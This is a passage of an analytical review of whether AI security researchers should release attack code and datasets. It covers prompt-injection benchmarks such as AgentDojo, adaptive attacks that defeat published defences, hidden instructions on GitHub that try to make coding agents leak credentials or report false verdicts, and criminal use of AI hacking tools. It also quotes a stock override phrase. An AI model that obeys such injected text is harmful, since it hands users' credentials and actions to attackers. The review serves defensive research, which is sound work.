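This comparison doesn't show that releasing code makes authors more careful. In the second group, 23 papers don't mention whether their code is available, and only four include a deliberate decision to withhold or restrict it. Authors who don't mention availability may write little about anything beyond the experiment. If so, the comparison is between thorough and less thorough papers, and it shows very little about the effects of withholding code.

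The audit partly supports this. Of the 19 papers that Happe and Cito found through citations, all preprints, 68% came with code or prompts, compared with 40% of the 35 from Scopus. Their authors also discussed ethics about 1.5 times as often. The kind of paper may therefore explain both the release and the discussion, although none of these differences was statistically significant.

The samples are also small, and Happe and Cito report no significance test for the comparison of 70% with 44%. Fisher's exact test, which they use elsewhere in the audit, gives a p-value of about 0.10 for that comparison and about 0.39 for the comparison of 41% with 26%. The audit includes five of their own papers, all of which release material and recognise dual use. Excluding them lowers the 70% to 64%.

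Even if the difference is real, it may arise because authors who plan to publish an attack tool expect questions about it and so add a paragraph on misuse. The equal figures for concrete countermeasures fit this explanation fairly well. A better test would compare papers from the same conference before and after it began to require artefacts, as USENIX Security did in 2025. Most of the papers in this audit predate the 2026 rules, so the audit can provide the "before" data for such a comparison.

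### The same gap in language-processing research

*NLP Security and Ethics, in the Wild* (Lent, Galinkin and colleagues, *Transactions of the Association for Computational Linguistics*, 2025) is a similar audit of security research in natural-language processing (NLP). The team searched the field's main archive for work on adversarial inputs, hidden backdoors in models and the reconstruction of private training data, and collected 80 peer-reviewed papers from 2019 to 2024. Some present attacks, some defences and some both. After comparing the sample with a much larger citation search, the team estimated that it contains at least 35% of the relevant papers at the field's main conferences.

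Authors did not discuss ethics in 51% of the papers, and they mentioned possible misuse in 37%. None reported coordinated disclosure, which means telling those who can fix a flaw before telling the public. This is partly because most of the work concerned old, freely available models, for which it is unclear whom to tell.

For 36% of the papers, no code was available because the paper gave no link, the link was dead or the repository was empty. Lent and colleagues consider this a failing. Authors commonly justify publishing an attack by the need to raise awareness of it, and Lent and colleagues think they should normally also release the code that defenders need. They argue that criminals will always find the time to rebuild an attack from its description, whereas defenders are busy with other work. To show how fast attackers move, they cite the security company Rapid7, which reported that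 attackers exploited more than half of widely exploited vulnerabilities within a day of disclosure. That figure is for ordinary software flaws, and it could equally support publishing less.

If a team withholds its attack code for security reasons, Happe and Cito record a countermeasure, while Lent and colleagues record a missing repository. The two audits still partly agree, because Lent and colleagues accept that release is sometimes inappropriate. In those cases they want authors to explain this in the paper, and to consider whether to publish the attack at all if the code is too dangerous to share. Authors who withhold code without saying why would lose marks in both audits, which seems right, because readers can't tell whether they were being careful or negligent.

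### "Attackers already have the technique"

Authors who do defend a release tend to use one of a few arguments, commonly that it gives attackers nothing new. Guo, Liu and colleagues (2026) make this argument in *MIRAGE* for an attack on agents that operate phone apps. Their software finds where other users' content, such as a product review, appears in an ordinary screenshot. It then writes text that suits the page and draws it into the image in the app's own style. They made 1,111 such screenshots from ten popular apps and tested five models on them as phone agents. Depending on the model, the agent chose the attacker's action in 23.0% to 30.2% of cases.

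They release both the code and the finished screenshots. In their ethics section, they argue that the value for defence research outweighs the "marginal uplift to adversaries who already have these techniques". This is a claim about marginal risk, the harm that a release adds to what attackers could already do. It holds only if attackers already have something about as good and the new material saves them little time or skill.

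Guo and colleagues have better evidence on the first point than they use. They compared MIRAGE with AgentHazard, an earlier benchmark whose attack texts are public. On the three apps that both cover, the older texts succeeded more often against all five models, by 5 to 21 percentage points. The comparison is rough, since the two sets use different screenshots and the older one covers only two attack goals on those apps. Still, an attacker who wanted the highest success rate would have had little reason to wait for MIRAGE. A real attacker also has no use for the code that draws text into screenshots, because they can post a review and the app will display it.

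The second point is more doubtful. In the same paper, Guo and colleagues present MIRAGE as the first automated pipeline for generating realistic attacks of this kind. Automation saves work, so they can't easily claim it as a contribution and also maintain that attackers gain almost nothing from it. When they replaced MIRAGE's text generator with fixed templates, the attack success rate fell from 33% to 21% on one model and from 24% to 10% on another, though the samples differed between versions, so part of the drop may have other causes. An attacker who now relies on templates would probably do better with the released generator.

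Their ethics section also offers no evidence about what criminals use. They refer to "current red-teaming practice", but red-teamers test systems in order to improve them. If other researchers have published a technique, attackers could have it, but this doesn't show that they do. I think the argument is about half proven, since it is convincing for the finished screenshots and rather less so for the code.

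### "Publication exposes weak defences"

Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations*, base their justification on what their attack reveals. The attack targets an image classifier, a model that assigns a label to a picture. The attacker sees only the label, not the model's parameters or its confidence, and keeps altering the picture and checking the new label until the classifier gets it wrong.

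The researchers tested the attack on live image-recognition services run by Google, Tencent, Baidu and Imagga. Under the looser of two limits on how much the image could change, one version succeeded in 97% to 100% of attempts, depending on the service, and needed about 16 queries on average. ADBA, an earlier attack, succeeded in 56% to 99%. The team concludes that companies can't protect a classifier by hiding everything except the label. They accept that criminals could use the code to get past content filters, but argue that the benefit of exposing the weakness and prompting better defences outweighs this risk.

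The success rates reported in the paper are enough to expose the weakness, so publishing the code as well requires a further reason, for example that defenders can't test a new defence properly without it. The team mentions reproducibility in the open-science appendix but doesn't weigh it against the risk of misuse. Han and colleagues' defence of WebMirage has a similar gap, since their warning about silence is a reason to publish the paper but not necessarily the code.

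The hard-label attack paper promises a "responsible usage license" to limit misuse. A licence can influence companies and universities, which have reputations and can be sued, but it is unlikely to influence someone who is already breaking the law by spreading illegal images. Enforcing it would also require somebody to notice a breach, identify the person and take action, and the ethics section doesn't set out the licence's terms or name anyone to enforce them. The code, data and model weights are public on Zenodo, where the team could have restricted access.

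### "The release is for research"

In *DIBench*, Hu, Mo and colleagues (2026) justify their release by its purpose. They study phone agents that choose between several products, hotels or restaurants. An attacker plants text in the title or picture of one option, and the agent may then choose it even though the user asked for the cheapest. The rest of the task looks normal.

The benchmark measures how often an attack steers an agent to the attacker's option, which simpler tests miss. With one agent, the planted text did this in 45.8% of attempts. It also raised the share of tasks in which the agent settled on an option from 42.0% to 72.4%, so counting only completed tasks would have suggested that the agent had improved.

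Hu and colleagues write that they release DIBench for measurement and defence research, and "not for one-click attack deployment against external apps". The release still includes the malicious content, with 36,672 injected examples alongside 1,000 clean ones. Its entries contain either the altered screenshots or the definitions needed to produce the injections in a simulated app. Hu and colleagues did not post any of this on a live platform.

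Hu and colleagues answered yes to the NeurIPS checklist's question about safeguards. They said they had altered only screenshots, published nothing on live platforms, made no transactions and collected no private data. These measures protected shoppers and merchants during the experiments. Their list also included documentation and a stated purpose, the only items that apply after the release, but neither stops anyone from using the files differently. Happe and Cito found the same confusion between a safe experiment and a safe release throughout the 54 papers they examined.

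There are better reasons to think that DIBench is fairly harmless. An attacker can't upload a screenshot of a whole app to a shop, so they would have to extract the planted text and put it into a real listing. The five basic types of text follow templates from earlier publications, so Hu and colleagues would have had a stronger argument if they had said that the techniques were already public, rather than appealing to DIBench's purpose. According to their description, the release also labels each example's intended target and type of injection, but not which agents it fooled, so an attacker would still have to find out which examples work. The paper's tables give some guidance. In the simulated apps, the strongest type of text against GPT-5.2 succeeded in 23.4% of attempts, and another type in only 3.8%.

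### "The examples were already public"

Researchers often assemble datasets from material that others have published, and can then argue that they are releasing nothing new. Young and Moody (2026) could perhaps have made this argument for the dataset in *A Validated Prompt Bank for Malicious Code Generation*, but they restricted access to it. They collected 3,133 harmful requests from four public benchmarks. Five AI models then judged whether each request asked for working malicious code or only for an explanation, and the majority decided the label. All five agreed on 69.3% of the requests. The final dataset has 1,554 requests for code and, for comparison, 388 requests for knowledge.

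The collection of code requests is on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and datasets. It is due to open to genuine researchers on request once the paper is final. The labels and the code that combines the four sources are openly available on GitHub.

Drawing examples from public sources justifies releasing them only if collecting, cleaning and labelling them gives an attacker nothing useful. Young and Moody offer their collection because it spares other researchers the work of selecting and filtering requests, and it would spare an attacker the same work. The saving is probably small here, because an attacker with a request for malware still needs a model to comply with it. The labels record what kind of thing is requested, but not which models would provide it.

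Young and Moody's choice of what to restrict is still somewhat puzzling. The four sources, the code that combines them and the labels are all public, so a determined person could probably rebuild much of the restricted collection. The restriction may deter casual misuse, but it can't do much more. For a collection of public attacks whose labels recorded which model each attack had worked against, it would make more sense to restrict the labels and leave the examples open.

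## Does open release make defences better?

Researchers who publish attack artefacts usually expect defenders to benefit. Others could repeat an attack and check its success rate. Developers could run it against their own agents and fix what it exposes. Anyone who builds a new attack or defence could compare it with older ones under the same conditions. The evidence for these benefits is strongest for shared test environments and weakest for fixed collections of attacks.

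### Can others repeat the attacks?

*Domain-Conditioned Safety in Frontier Computer-Using Agents* (Saban, 2026) audited six papers on attacks against agents that operate a browser or a whole computer. They were RL-Hammer, which trains an attack model by reinforcement learning; the benchmarks WASP, TRAP and RedTeamCUA; the MUZZLE study; and a study of malicious pop-ups. Saban recorded whether developers still offered the attacked models in April 2026 and whether the researchers had released the exact injected texts behind their headline results.

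| Paper | Reported success rate | Model attacked | Can an outsider repeat it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| RL-Hammer | 98%; 26% | GPT-4o; Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Only with its attack model |
| WASP | 58.3% (intermediate step) | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | No |
| TRAP | 25% on average | Six models | Partly |
| RedTeamCUA | 42.9%; 60% | Claude 3.7 Sonnet; Claude Sonnet 4.5 | No |
| MUZZLE | No single figure | Several | Partly |
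| Pop-ups | 86% | GPT-4o | Partly |

By Saban's count, five of the six teams released none of these texts and the pop-up team released some. Saban also concludes that four of the six results can never be reproduced at full fidelity, because the texts are missing and the model has been retired. But in the audit's own details, only WASP clearly meets both conditions. Some of the models that TRAP and MUZZLE attacked were still available and, according to an appendix, so were both of RedTeamCUA's.

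A model's retirement can also prevent testing, even when the attack texts are available. Saban had planned to test Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but Anthropic withdrew it first, which no release by the attack researchers could have prevented. Attacks on open-weight models, such as WebMirage, are less affected by this problem because copies of the weights can remain available.

Without the original texts, Saban wrote 56 attack templates by hand from published descriptions and tried them on eight simulated websites. The resulting benchmark covers 793 test runs. Of these, 564 were short tasks on two older models, Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4o. About 6.5% of the attacks there worked, nearly all by telling the agent that its task was already finished. On longer tasks with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were then current, Saban counted no successes in 140 runs. (This leaves out two successes on a banking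 task with an outdated answer key, and the totals suggest that four of the 140 runs contained no attack.)

That result of zero is weak evidence about the six papers, because only ten of the templates closely imitated their techniques and none of those ten was run more than four times. An attack that works 30% of the time would fail four times in a row about a quarter of the time. Saban accepts that the templates are approximations and that the originals might still work.

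Better attacks do work on one of the two models. Anthropic's system card for Claude Sonnet 5 (June 2026), a document on the model's tests and safeguards, reports on attacks by professional red-teamers in 129 browser scenarios. With the product's extra safeguards switched off, the red-teamers hijacked Sonnet 4.6 in 50.7% of attempts and at least once in 98 scenarios. With the safeguards on, they succeeded in 1.16% of attempts. Saban thinks the published attacks succeed so often because a machine optimised their wording. Anthropic's result suggests that skilled people can find effective wording too. In either case, a team that rebuilds an attack from a paper's description may produce a much weaker one and wrongly conclude that its agent is safe.

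Saban had more success with work whose materials were public. VPI-Bench is a benchmark of attacks that reach the agent through what it sees on the screen. Saban ran its public test pages unchanged against both newer models, for about $10. In six of 50 runs, the agent took at least a first step towards the attacker's goal. Five were among the 20 runs with malicious text in emails or chat messages, and one was among the 30 runs with pop-ups. The hand-written templates had not exposed this weakness, although they reached the agent by a different route.

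Artefacts that run can still produce wrong results. *From Runnable to Verifiable* (2026) examined the artefacts of 18 papers that use AI models or agents to confirm software vulnerabilities. Eleven ran to completion, some only after repairs to the software environment. The study then took 30 cases in which an artefact had signalled a vulnerability and reran the artefact against a patched version without the flaw. The artefact still signalled success in 20 of those cases.

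This is a small sample from a neighbouring field, but few measurements of reproducibility are as direct. It goes further than USENIX Security's check that artefacts are functional, because it tests whether a program that runs also gives the right answer. Attacks on agents need the same check. An evaluation script should count the attack as failed when the agent only writes the attacker's command, or when the task would have gone wrong without any attack.

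### How developers use AgentDojo

AgentDojo, an open-source test environment from researchers at ETH Zurich, is the best-documented case of developers using openly released attack material. In it, an AI agent uses simulated tools for office tasks, travel, Slack messages and banking. Each test pairs an ordinary user request with a malicious task hidden in data the agent reads. The attack succeeds if the agent carries out the malicious task.

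*Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* (January 2025) describes how the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) used AgentDojo. CAISI staff spent several days fixing AgentDojo's bugs and adding tasks. In the new tasks, a hijacked agent would run a stranger's program, send out large amounts of the user's data, or email phishing links to everyone the user was due to meet. The agent, which ran on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, often complied. CAISI then published its changes. Building an environment from scratch would surely have taken much longer than several days.

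CAISI also found that the average success rate across five malicious tasks was 57%, but success varied widely between tasks, which ranged from sending a harmless email to stealing files for ransom. Attacks often succeeded at running a malicious program, which matters more than the average. Annotations that record the intended harm make this breakdown possible, and they reveal much less than labels showing which models an attack works on.

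xAI has reported AgentDojo results for its Grok models. In its *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025), xAI wrote that earlier versions had been susceptible to hijacking and that it had added safeguards, including instructions given to the model before each conversation. With these safeguards, AgentDojo's attacks succeeded 2% of the time. The *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025) gives 5% for the version that reasons before answering and 1% for the version that does not. In the *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026), the figure is 33%. xAI did not explain the rise, and wrote in the same document that safety training had greatly improved the system's robustness.

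The test settings may have differed between these documents, so Grok may not have become 16 times easier to hijack. But outsiders could notice the jump only because xAI had kept using the same public test. Outsiders lost that comparison with the *Grok 4.6 Model Card* (2026), whose contents list includes a jailbreak test but no prompt injection test.

Meta also tests the guardrails for its open-weight models on AgentDojo. The guardrails reduced attack success from 17.6% to 1.75%, according to VentureBeat, which compared four developers' published safety tests in 2026. Meta was the only one of the four using AgentDojo. Anthropic used an adaptive attack tool, its own browser scenarios, and a benchmark from the company Gray Swan and the UK's AI Security Institute. OpenAI reported an internal test with known attacks, and Google had published no prompt-injection results for its Gemini 3 models.

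*Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (Shi, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes a set of automated attacks that Google DeepMind runs continuously against past, current and future versions of Gemini. One of them, TAP, comes from published research. The team used what it learned to train Gemini 2.5 on adversarial examples, and found that such training can make a model harder to attack without noticeably harming its other abilities.

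This is the clearest link here between published attack research and a change to a commercial model. It supports publishing methods, but only indirectly supports releasing code, because a company of Google's size could probably have written its own version of TAP from the paper. Smaller companies, universities and government testers have more to gain from working code and a ready-made environment.

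### Why a fixed set of attacks flatters a defence

A public set of attacks tests every defence on the same attacks, but the comparison can mislead if one defence was trained on that set. Suppose the set contains 100 attacks, all of which work on an undefended agent. One team trains a filter to recognise their wording, and it stops 98. Another team restricts what the agent may do after reading a stranger's text, which stops 80. The filter scores higher, but its score doesn't show how well it would stop attacks that are worded differently.

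An attacker now rewrites all 100 attacks in unfamiliar language. The filter recognises only ten of them, so the attack success rate against it rises to 90%. The rate against the restrictions stays at 20% because they don't depend on wording and still stop 80. A company that chose its defence by results on the public set would have bought the filter, which is weaker against the rewritten attacks.

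In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), several of them from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, tested 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections. The original papers reported attack success rates near zero for most of these defences, but adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12. In the automated attacks, a program proposes a malicious text, tries it on the defended system, scores the result and revises the text.

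Two of the defences rely on the wording of the prompt. Spotlighting marks the untrusted content so the model can tell it apart from the user's instructions, and Prompt Sandwiching repeats the user's request after that content. AgentDojo's fixed attacks had success rates as low as 1% against them, but an adaptive search succeeded in over 95% of attempts against both. For MetaSecAlign, which trains the model on adversarial examples, the success rate rose from 2% with the fixed attacks to 96% with the adaptive search.

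Detectors trained on known attacks did little better. The adaptive search got past three of them more than 90% of the time, and a fourth, PIGuard, 71% of the time. One of the three was PromptGuard, a component of Meta's guardrails, so Meta's 1.75% may be too optimistic, although Nasr and colleagues did not attack the full set of guardrails. They still think detectors are worth having for stopping some unsophisticated attacks.

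Nasr and colleagues blame weak defences on the small size of public attack sets and on developers building defences with those examples in view. A spam filter that learns only from old spam is still useful because much new spam resembles it, but a determined attacker looks for attacks unlike those used to build the defence.

CAISI found much the same with a single agent. CAISI and the UK's AI Security Institute wrote new attacks using some of AgentDojo's office tasks and tested them on others they had set aside. The strongest of AgentDojo's own attacks succeeded 11% of the time, and the strongest new one 81%. The average success rate also rose from 57% to 80% when CAISI repeated each of its five malicious tasks 25 times.

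*Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) reports that three of the defences that did best against fixed attacks, including PIGuard and MetaSecAlign, let through up to 50% of adaptive ones. The adaptive tests used 40 cases chosen because they were vulnerable, so the figure is probably higher than it would be across all cases.

*Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) reports more than 20,000 adaptive attempts to extract secrets from systems with nine defence configurations. Every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed. The only one that held was a filter in ordinary program code that checked each reply before the user saw it, with no leaks in 15,000 attacks. Such a filter is well suited to blocking a known secret, but it would be much harder to write one that detects when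 an agent has clicked on the wrong product.

Adaptive attacks make it harder to compare defences on equal terms, which was the appeal of a public set. Nasr and colleagues chose whichever attack seemed most likely to beat each defence, and they warn that their figures should not be used to rank the 12 defences. Similarly, Anthropic's attack tool for coding agents had been refined against Sonnet 4.6, so that model looks worse than it should in comparisons with newer ones. A reasonable compromise is to share the environment and the scoring, give every attacker the same number of attempts, and treat results on fixed attacks as a minimum estimate of how vulnerable a defence is.

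### Which parts help defenders most?

Defenders seem to gain most from an environment in which they can run new attacks. CAISI kept AgentDojo's simulated tools but replaced its attacks, and found a weakness that the old attacks had largely missed. An environment gives attackers little help, so security is rarely a good reason to withhold one.

The value of attack code depends on how hard the attack is to rebuild. For prompt injections in plain text, a specific team's code may add little. Nasr and colleagues used existing ideas, and in one comparison their automated search succeeded 69% of the time, while the people in their red-teaming contest collectively succeeded every time. Code matters more for adversarial images, because a person can't adjust thousands of pixels by trial and error. Releasing WebMirage's optimisation code would save weeks of work for a developer testing a new defence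 against an adapted version of the attack, but it would save a capable attacker the same work.

Finished examples are most useful for checking a paper's headline figure and for testing whether an update has reintroduced an old vulnerability. However, an artefact committee can check the figure privately. Labelled examples can also be used to train a detector, but detectors have failed against adaptive attacks, which weakens this argument for release. A detector trained on one team's adversarial images may also be of little use for detecting another team's.

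Defenders also need the code for other people's defences. Releasing it carries some risk, though less than releasing attack code. The defence MELON runs the agent a second time without the user's request and checks whether it still takes the same actions. Nasr and colleagues' search succeeded against MELON in 76% of attempts when the attacker did not know how it worked, and in 95% when the attacker had full knowledge of the paper and the code. Nasr and colleagues urge authors to publish their defences in a form that others can easily attack. A defence that stays secret may look stronger than it is because fewer people have tried to break it.

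### Does anyone reuse what researchers release?

These benefits depend on somebody using the files. In *Living Artifacts*, Mirkovic and Balenson (2026) argue that such use rarely leads to further progress in cybersecurity research. They accept that artefact evaluation has made code and datasets more available and improved their quality. But they argue that it has not yet increased reuse or led separate teams to work on common problems and build on one another's results, because it only checks each paper's claims.

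AgentDojo is an exception. CAISI, xAI, Meta and many other researchers use it to test defences. Inspect Evals' *AgentDojo* is a version that runs with a short command in Inspect, the UK government's evaluation software, and Stanford AIMS Lab has a database of AgentDojo results for 1,081 test items. Other people can add their own tasks, attacks and defences, and several groups have kept it working. A repository that accompanies a single attack paper usually offers neither advantage, and the people who wrote it may have moved on to other work by the time somebody finds a bug.

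Mirkovic and Balenson propose "living artifacts", which run readily on public research infrastructure and which other teams can extend in new versions. This is an excellent idea for environments, but volunteers who keep attack code working on each new model also do some of an attacker's work. Without maintenance, the code would gradually stop working as models and software change, making it less useful to criminals as well as researchers.

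The low rate of reuse weakens a common argument for release, that others will use the material to build defences. A release that only one developer downloads may still be justified if that developer uses it to find a serious flaw. But authors who expect many defenders to benefit should at least plan to maintain the material, and few authors mention maintenance when they justify releasing attack artefacts.

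### When the test becomes training data

Public examples can also lose their value as tests once models have been trained on them, a problem called contamination. Developers train models on text from the internet, which may include a published attack and perhaps an explanation of why it is malicious. The model may then recognise the example and refuse to follow it while remaining just as vulnerable to a reworded version, so the test result improves but the agent's users are no safer.

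AgentDojo would be easy for a model to recognise because its test prompts introduce the user as Emma Johnson, an employee of a company called Blue Sparrow Tech. A model trained on text where these names appear next to examples of prompt injection could become more cautious before it reached any malicious instruction. Some developers deliberately train defences on public attacks, which is sensible as protection but makes the same attacks useless for testing those defences.

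Direct measurements of contamination in attack sets are hard to find, so its extent is uncertain. Saban suspects a similar effect, since none of the hand-written templates worked on the newer models, possibly because their phrases resemble what safety training already teaches models to reject. Grok's AgentDojo results are a reason not to assume that contamination always dominates, because attacks succeeded more often against the later version, and a model that had memorised the test should have resisted them better.

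Developers take the risk of test examples ending up in training data seriously. xAI chose one of Grok 4.6's coding tests because it considered the test "highly contamination-resistant", and Anthropic says its 129 browser scenarios never appear in training. Held-out sets like these protect the measurement from contamination, but outsiders can't check the results. Contamination is less of a problem for attack code than for finished examples, because testers can use the code to generate new examples that no model has seen.

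## Does open release help attackers?

Attackers use attack code that others publish, and security companies documented several cases in 2026. It is much harder to say how many attacks would not have happened without that code. The longest record comes from ordinary software, where researchers have for decades published exploits, which are programs or inputs that take advantage of a flaw.

### Attacks on ordinary software

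In 2012, Bilge and Dumitras searched security data from 11 million computers and found 18 flaws that attackers had exploited before anyone disclosed them. These early attacks lasted 312 days on average, according to the review *Exploited Before It Was Fixed?* (2026). After disclosure, the volume of attacks rose by a factor of up to 100,000.

That figure is the largest rise among the 18 flaws, and it compares each flaw only with itself before disclosure. Disclosure usually includes an advisory and a fix, and sometimes exploit code, so nobody can tell from these data how much of the rise the code caused. Criminals already had a working exploit for each flaw, and attackers who started after disclosure may have copied that one instead of a researcher's.

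For most flaws, no exploit code ever appears in public. According to the same review, Householder and colleagues found public exploit code for 3,164 of 75,807 registered flaws, or about 4%. The median delay before the code was published was two days, and the mean was 91. Exploitation is about as rare. *Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS)* (2019) found recorded attacks on 921 of 25,159 flaws (3.7%), and used public exploit code as one predictor of which flaws attackers would exploit.

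Published exploit code can predict attacks without causing them. A serious flaw in popular software attracts both researchers, who write a demonstration, and criminals, who might have attacked it anyway. Severity and attention are correlated with exploitation even where exploits are sold rather than released for free. *Economic Factors of Vulnerability Trade and Exploitation* (2017) examined a criminal market and found that attackers had used 93% of the critical flaws on offer and 62% of the others. Exploits that the market's members discussed more were also more likely to appear in real attacks.

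Some evidence suggests that much public attack code goes unused. *My Software has a Vulnerability, should I worry?* (2013) compared Exploit-DB, a public archive of demonstration exploits, with the attacks that the security company Symantec had recorded. The archive was an unreliable guide to which flaws attackers exploit, and a worse one than the exploit kits that criminals sold to one another.

The order of events is also uncertain. *Expected Exploitability* (2021) estimated when exploits first appeared, because its sources did not record the dates. It used the earliest trace in attack toolkits, attack records or a file-sharing service for malware analysts. When half of all public exploits appear within two days, an error of a week can reverse the apparent order of the code's release and the attack. In many cases attackers clearly came first. Charrier and Weiner followed 138 exploited flaws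 that became public in 2023, and 97 of them were attacked before a fix existed, so later code may have spread those attacks but can't have started them.

The study with the best comparison group covers the disclosure of software flaws, not the release of attack code. *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (Mosk, 2026) compares firms that could and could not use Claude Mythos Preview, a model that is very good at finding such flaws. Anthropic gave some large American companies access in April 2026, but Chinese technology firms could not get it. Relative to the Chinese firms, the firms with access more than doubled the number of flaws they disclosed. The number of exploited flaws did not change, although it should have risen if publishing flaws mainly helped attackers. The share exploited within a month fell by 0.9 percentage points, from 1.4%.

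The share fell partly because disclosures doubled while the number of attacks stayed the same. The unchanged number of attacks is more informative, because it shows that firms can publish many more flaws without a matching rise in attacks, at least when they find the flaws themselves and fix them as quickly as before. However, Anthropic did not choose the firms at random, and an advisory helps an attacker less than a working exploit does. These studies link published code to exploitation but do not establish the cause of that link.

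### Hidden instructions on GitHub

Attacks on AI agents have a much shorter history. Nakibly and Babo (2026) made the fullest count so far in *Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?* by searching GitHub, where most open-source projects keep their code. Projects there use agents to sort bug reports ("issues") and review proposed changes ("pull requests"), and anyone with an account can write either. An author can also add a comment that GitHub doesn't display to people but an agent receives with the rest of the text.

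Nakibly and Babo collected every public GitHub issue and pull request from June to September 2026, about 95 million items, and added some 48 million older items and comments from an archive. A program picked out the 4.9 million with hidden text. Two AI models then filtered these in turn, leaving 13,141 that seemed to address an AI. More than half of those contained only text that GitHub had copied from a project's own forms. They checked the remaining 5,251 by hand, and also searched the introductory README files of two million popular projects.

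Researchers confirmed 2,281 items with hidden text for AI agents. Only 43 of them were attacks, about one in every 3.3 million items searched. Another four attacks were in READMEs. Two thirds of the 2,281 items came from projects that use hidden notes to coordinate their own agents. Others told agents, for example, what language to write in or which parts of a form to leave alone.

The hand review confirmed only 32 of the 1,019 items that the second AI model had labelled as attacks. A search for suspicious phrases also produced mostly false alarms. These made up 116 of its 123 matches, including 29 security discussions that quoted an attack. These errors are a reason for caution about other counts. For example, the security company Forcepoint found injections on the open web partly by looking for phrases such as "ignore previous instructions", according to Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt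 injection is taking hold in the wild*. Google searched snapshots of two to three billion web pages a month and, as Nakibly and Babo report, saw malicious attempts increase between late 2025 and early 2026.

The GitHub attackers chose their targets with some care. In 24 of the 43 attacks, the text addressed a particular agent that the project ran, usually the one that sorts new issues. Nineteen attacks were in projects of Microsoft, Google, OpenAI, Anthropic, GitHub or Elastic. Nine named the agent's actual tools or output fields, which the attacker could have learned only from the project's configuration. The commonest goal, in 19 attacks, was to steal passwords or access tokens. Sixteen tried to use the agent for a side job and eight to make it report a false verdict, for example that a harmless-looking submission had already passed review. (One account posted eleven of the side jobs on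 a single day, so there were far fewer than 43 attackers.)

These attacks have much the same targets and goals as those in published research. Researchers had already shown that text in pull-request titles and comments could make coding agents from Anthropic, Google and GitHub reveal credentials, and most of the attacked projects used agents that earlier public research had covered. But the attacks hide their instructions differently. Much of the research on hidden instructions concerns invisible Unicode, characters that a computer reads and a person can't see. Of 107 READMEs with text for AI agents, 105 used ordinary hidden comments, which take no skill, and one used invisible Unicode, to demand praise for a contributor. Nakibly and Babo did not search for invisible Unicode in issues and pull requests, so it may be more common there.

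Some of the attackers may have been researchers. Six attacks sent data to services that security testers often use to prove that an attack ran, and the typical account was almost three years old. The attacks' resemblance to published work therefore can't show that criminals copied it. The attacks also didn't become more frequent as more demonstrations came out. The complete four-month collection contains 15 from June, then five, eight and four from the following months. However, the study counts only hidden text, so it would miss malicious instructions placed in plain view.

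Nakibly and Babo then tested whether the attacks could work. They showed each one to five current models acting as the targeted agent, with imitation tools that did nothing. Four models never followed the attack's instructions. The fifth, OpenAI's small and fast GPT-5.6 Luna, followed them in eight of 43 cases (19%), and in none when the hidden comments were removed. They tested each model only once per attack, and real projects give their agents different instructions and sometimes use older models, so the true rate could be higher or lower.

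### The decision to release live attacks

Nakibly and Babo published their detection tool and every finding, including the malicious text. They left that text as they found it, except that they replaced stolen credentials with placeholders and removed usernames. They argue that agent developers could not otherwise test their systems against what real attackers write. They warn users to treat the text as untrusted and never give it to an agent that can act.

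The paper's case for release is stronger than most. Anybody could already read the attacks, and on 10 November 2026, 34 of the 43 were still online and intact. A project can also defend itself easily by stripping hidden comments written by outsiders before its agent reads them. But the release saves an attacker from having to find the 43 attacks among 143 million items. The paper also identifies several that fooled the small model, which makes it a short label file of the kind discussed earlier. Since those attacks worked on one model out of five, the gain for an attacker is probably modest.

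However, the release could cause harm even if nobody who downloads it intends any. Most attack code does nothing until somebody runs it, but a prompt injection can take effect when an agent merely reads it. Suppose a researcher asks a coding agent to download the dataset and count how many attacks target passwords. When the agent opens the file, the model receives the attackers' instructions in the same stream of text as the researcher's request. If the agent can run commands on a computer that holds the researcher's credentials, it may try to hand them over.

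A written warning protects people who read it before opening the data, but an agent may open the data first. Even an agent that has read the warning may still follow the attack, because both are text in the model's input. Nineteen of the 43 attacks target any coding agent that reads them, so they could trigger by accident in a laboratory as easily as in a project. Small, fast models seem the most vulnerable, and people tend to use them to sort thousands of files. Papers that print their malicious text in full create the same risk for anyone who has an agent summarise them.

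Nakibly and Babo faced this hazard because their classifiers had to read everything the attackers wrote. They marked the hidden text as data, removed any imitation of those marks, and told the models never to follow the text. They also gave the models in the replay no working tools. This last precaution is the most dependable, because it works even if a model follows the hidden text. Finished adversarial images are less dangerous to agents that come across them, since they mostly fail on models unrelated to the one they were built on.

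### Criminal use of AI hacking tools

Criminal use of released attack tools is better documented than criminal use of released attacks on agents, but reports mix evidence with rumour. The best-known example is HexStrike AI, an open-source program from 2025 that lets AI agents operate more than 150 security tools. Its developer presents it as an aid for authorised testing. The Hacker News (2025) reported that attackers were trying to use it on newly disclosed flaws in Citrix network equipment.

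The source was the security company Check Point. According to its account on the site of its partner WWT, people in underground channels began discussing using HexStrike against the Citrix flaws within hours of the tool's release. SC Media repeated Check Point's statement that criminals had begun to use the tool, but the details it gave were also about forum discussions. OECD's *HexStrike AI Weaponized for Rapid Zero-Day Exploits Against Citrix Systems* (2025), an AI-written entry in the intergovernmental organisation's AI incident monitor, covers the same story but describes "real-world security breaches", so someone who read only that entry would mistake forum discussions for a documented attack.

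The evidence is firmer for CyberStrikeAI, a similar open-source platform. Amazon had identified a server behind an AI-assisted campaign against FortiGate firewalls. *Tracking CyberStrikeAI Usage*, by the internet-monitoring company Team Cymru, reports that this server was running CyberStrikeAI and exchanging traffic with FortiGate devices. The Hacker News (2026) wrote that the attacker used the platform to carry out the attacks. That is a reasonable reading, but the traffic records show only which machines communicated, not what the tool did.

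Team Cymru also found 21 internet addresses running CyberStrikeAI between 20 January and 26 February 2026, and expects criminal use to grow. It does not show that the other 20 belonged to attackers. Students and professional testers use such tools too, which makes misuse hard to measure.

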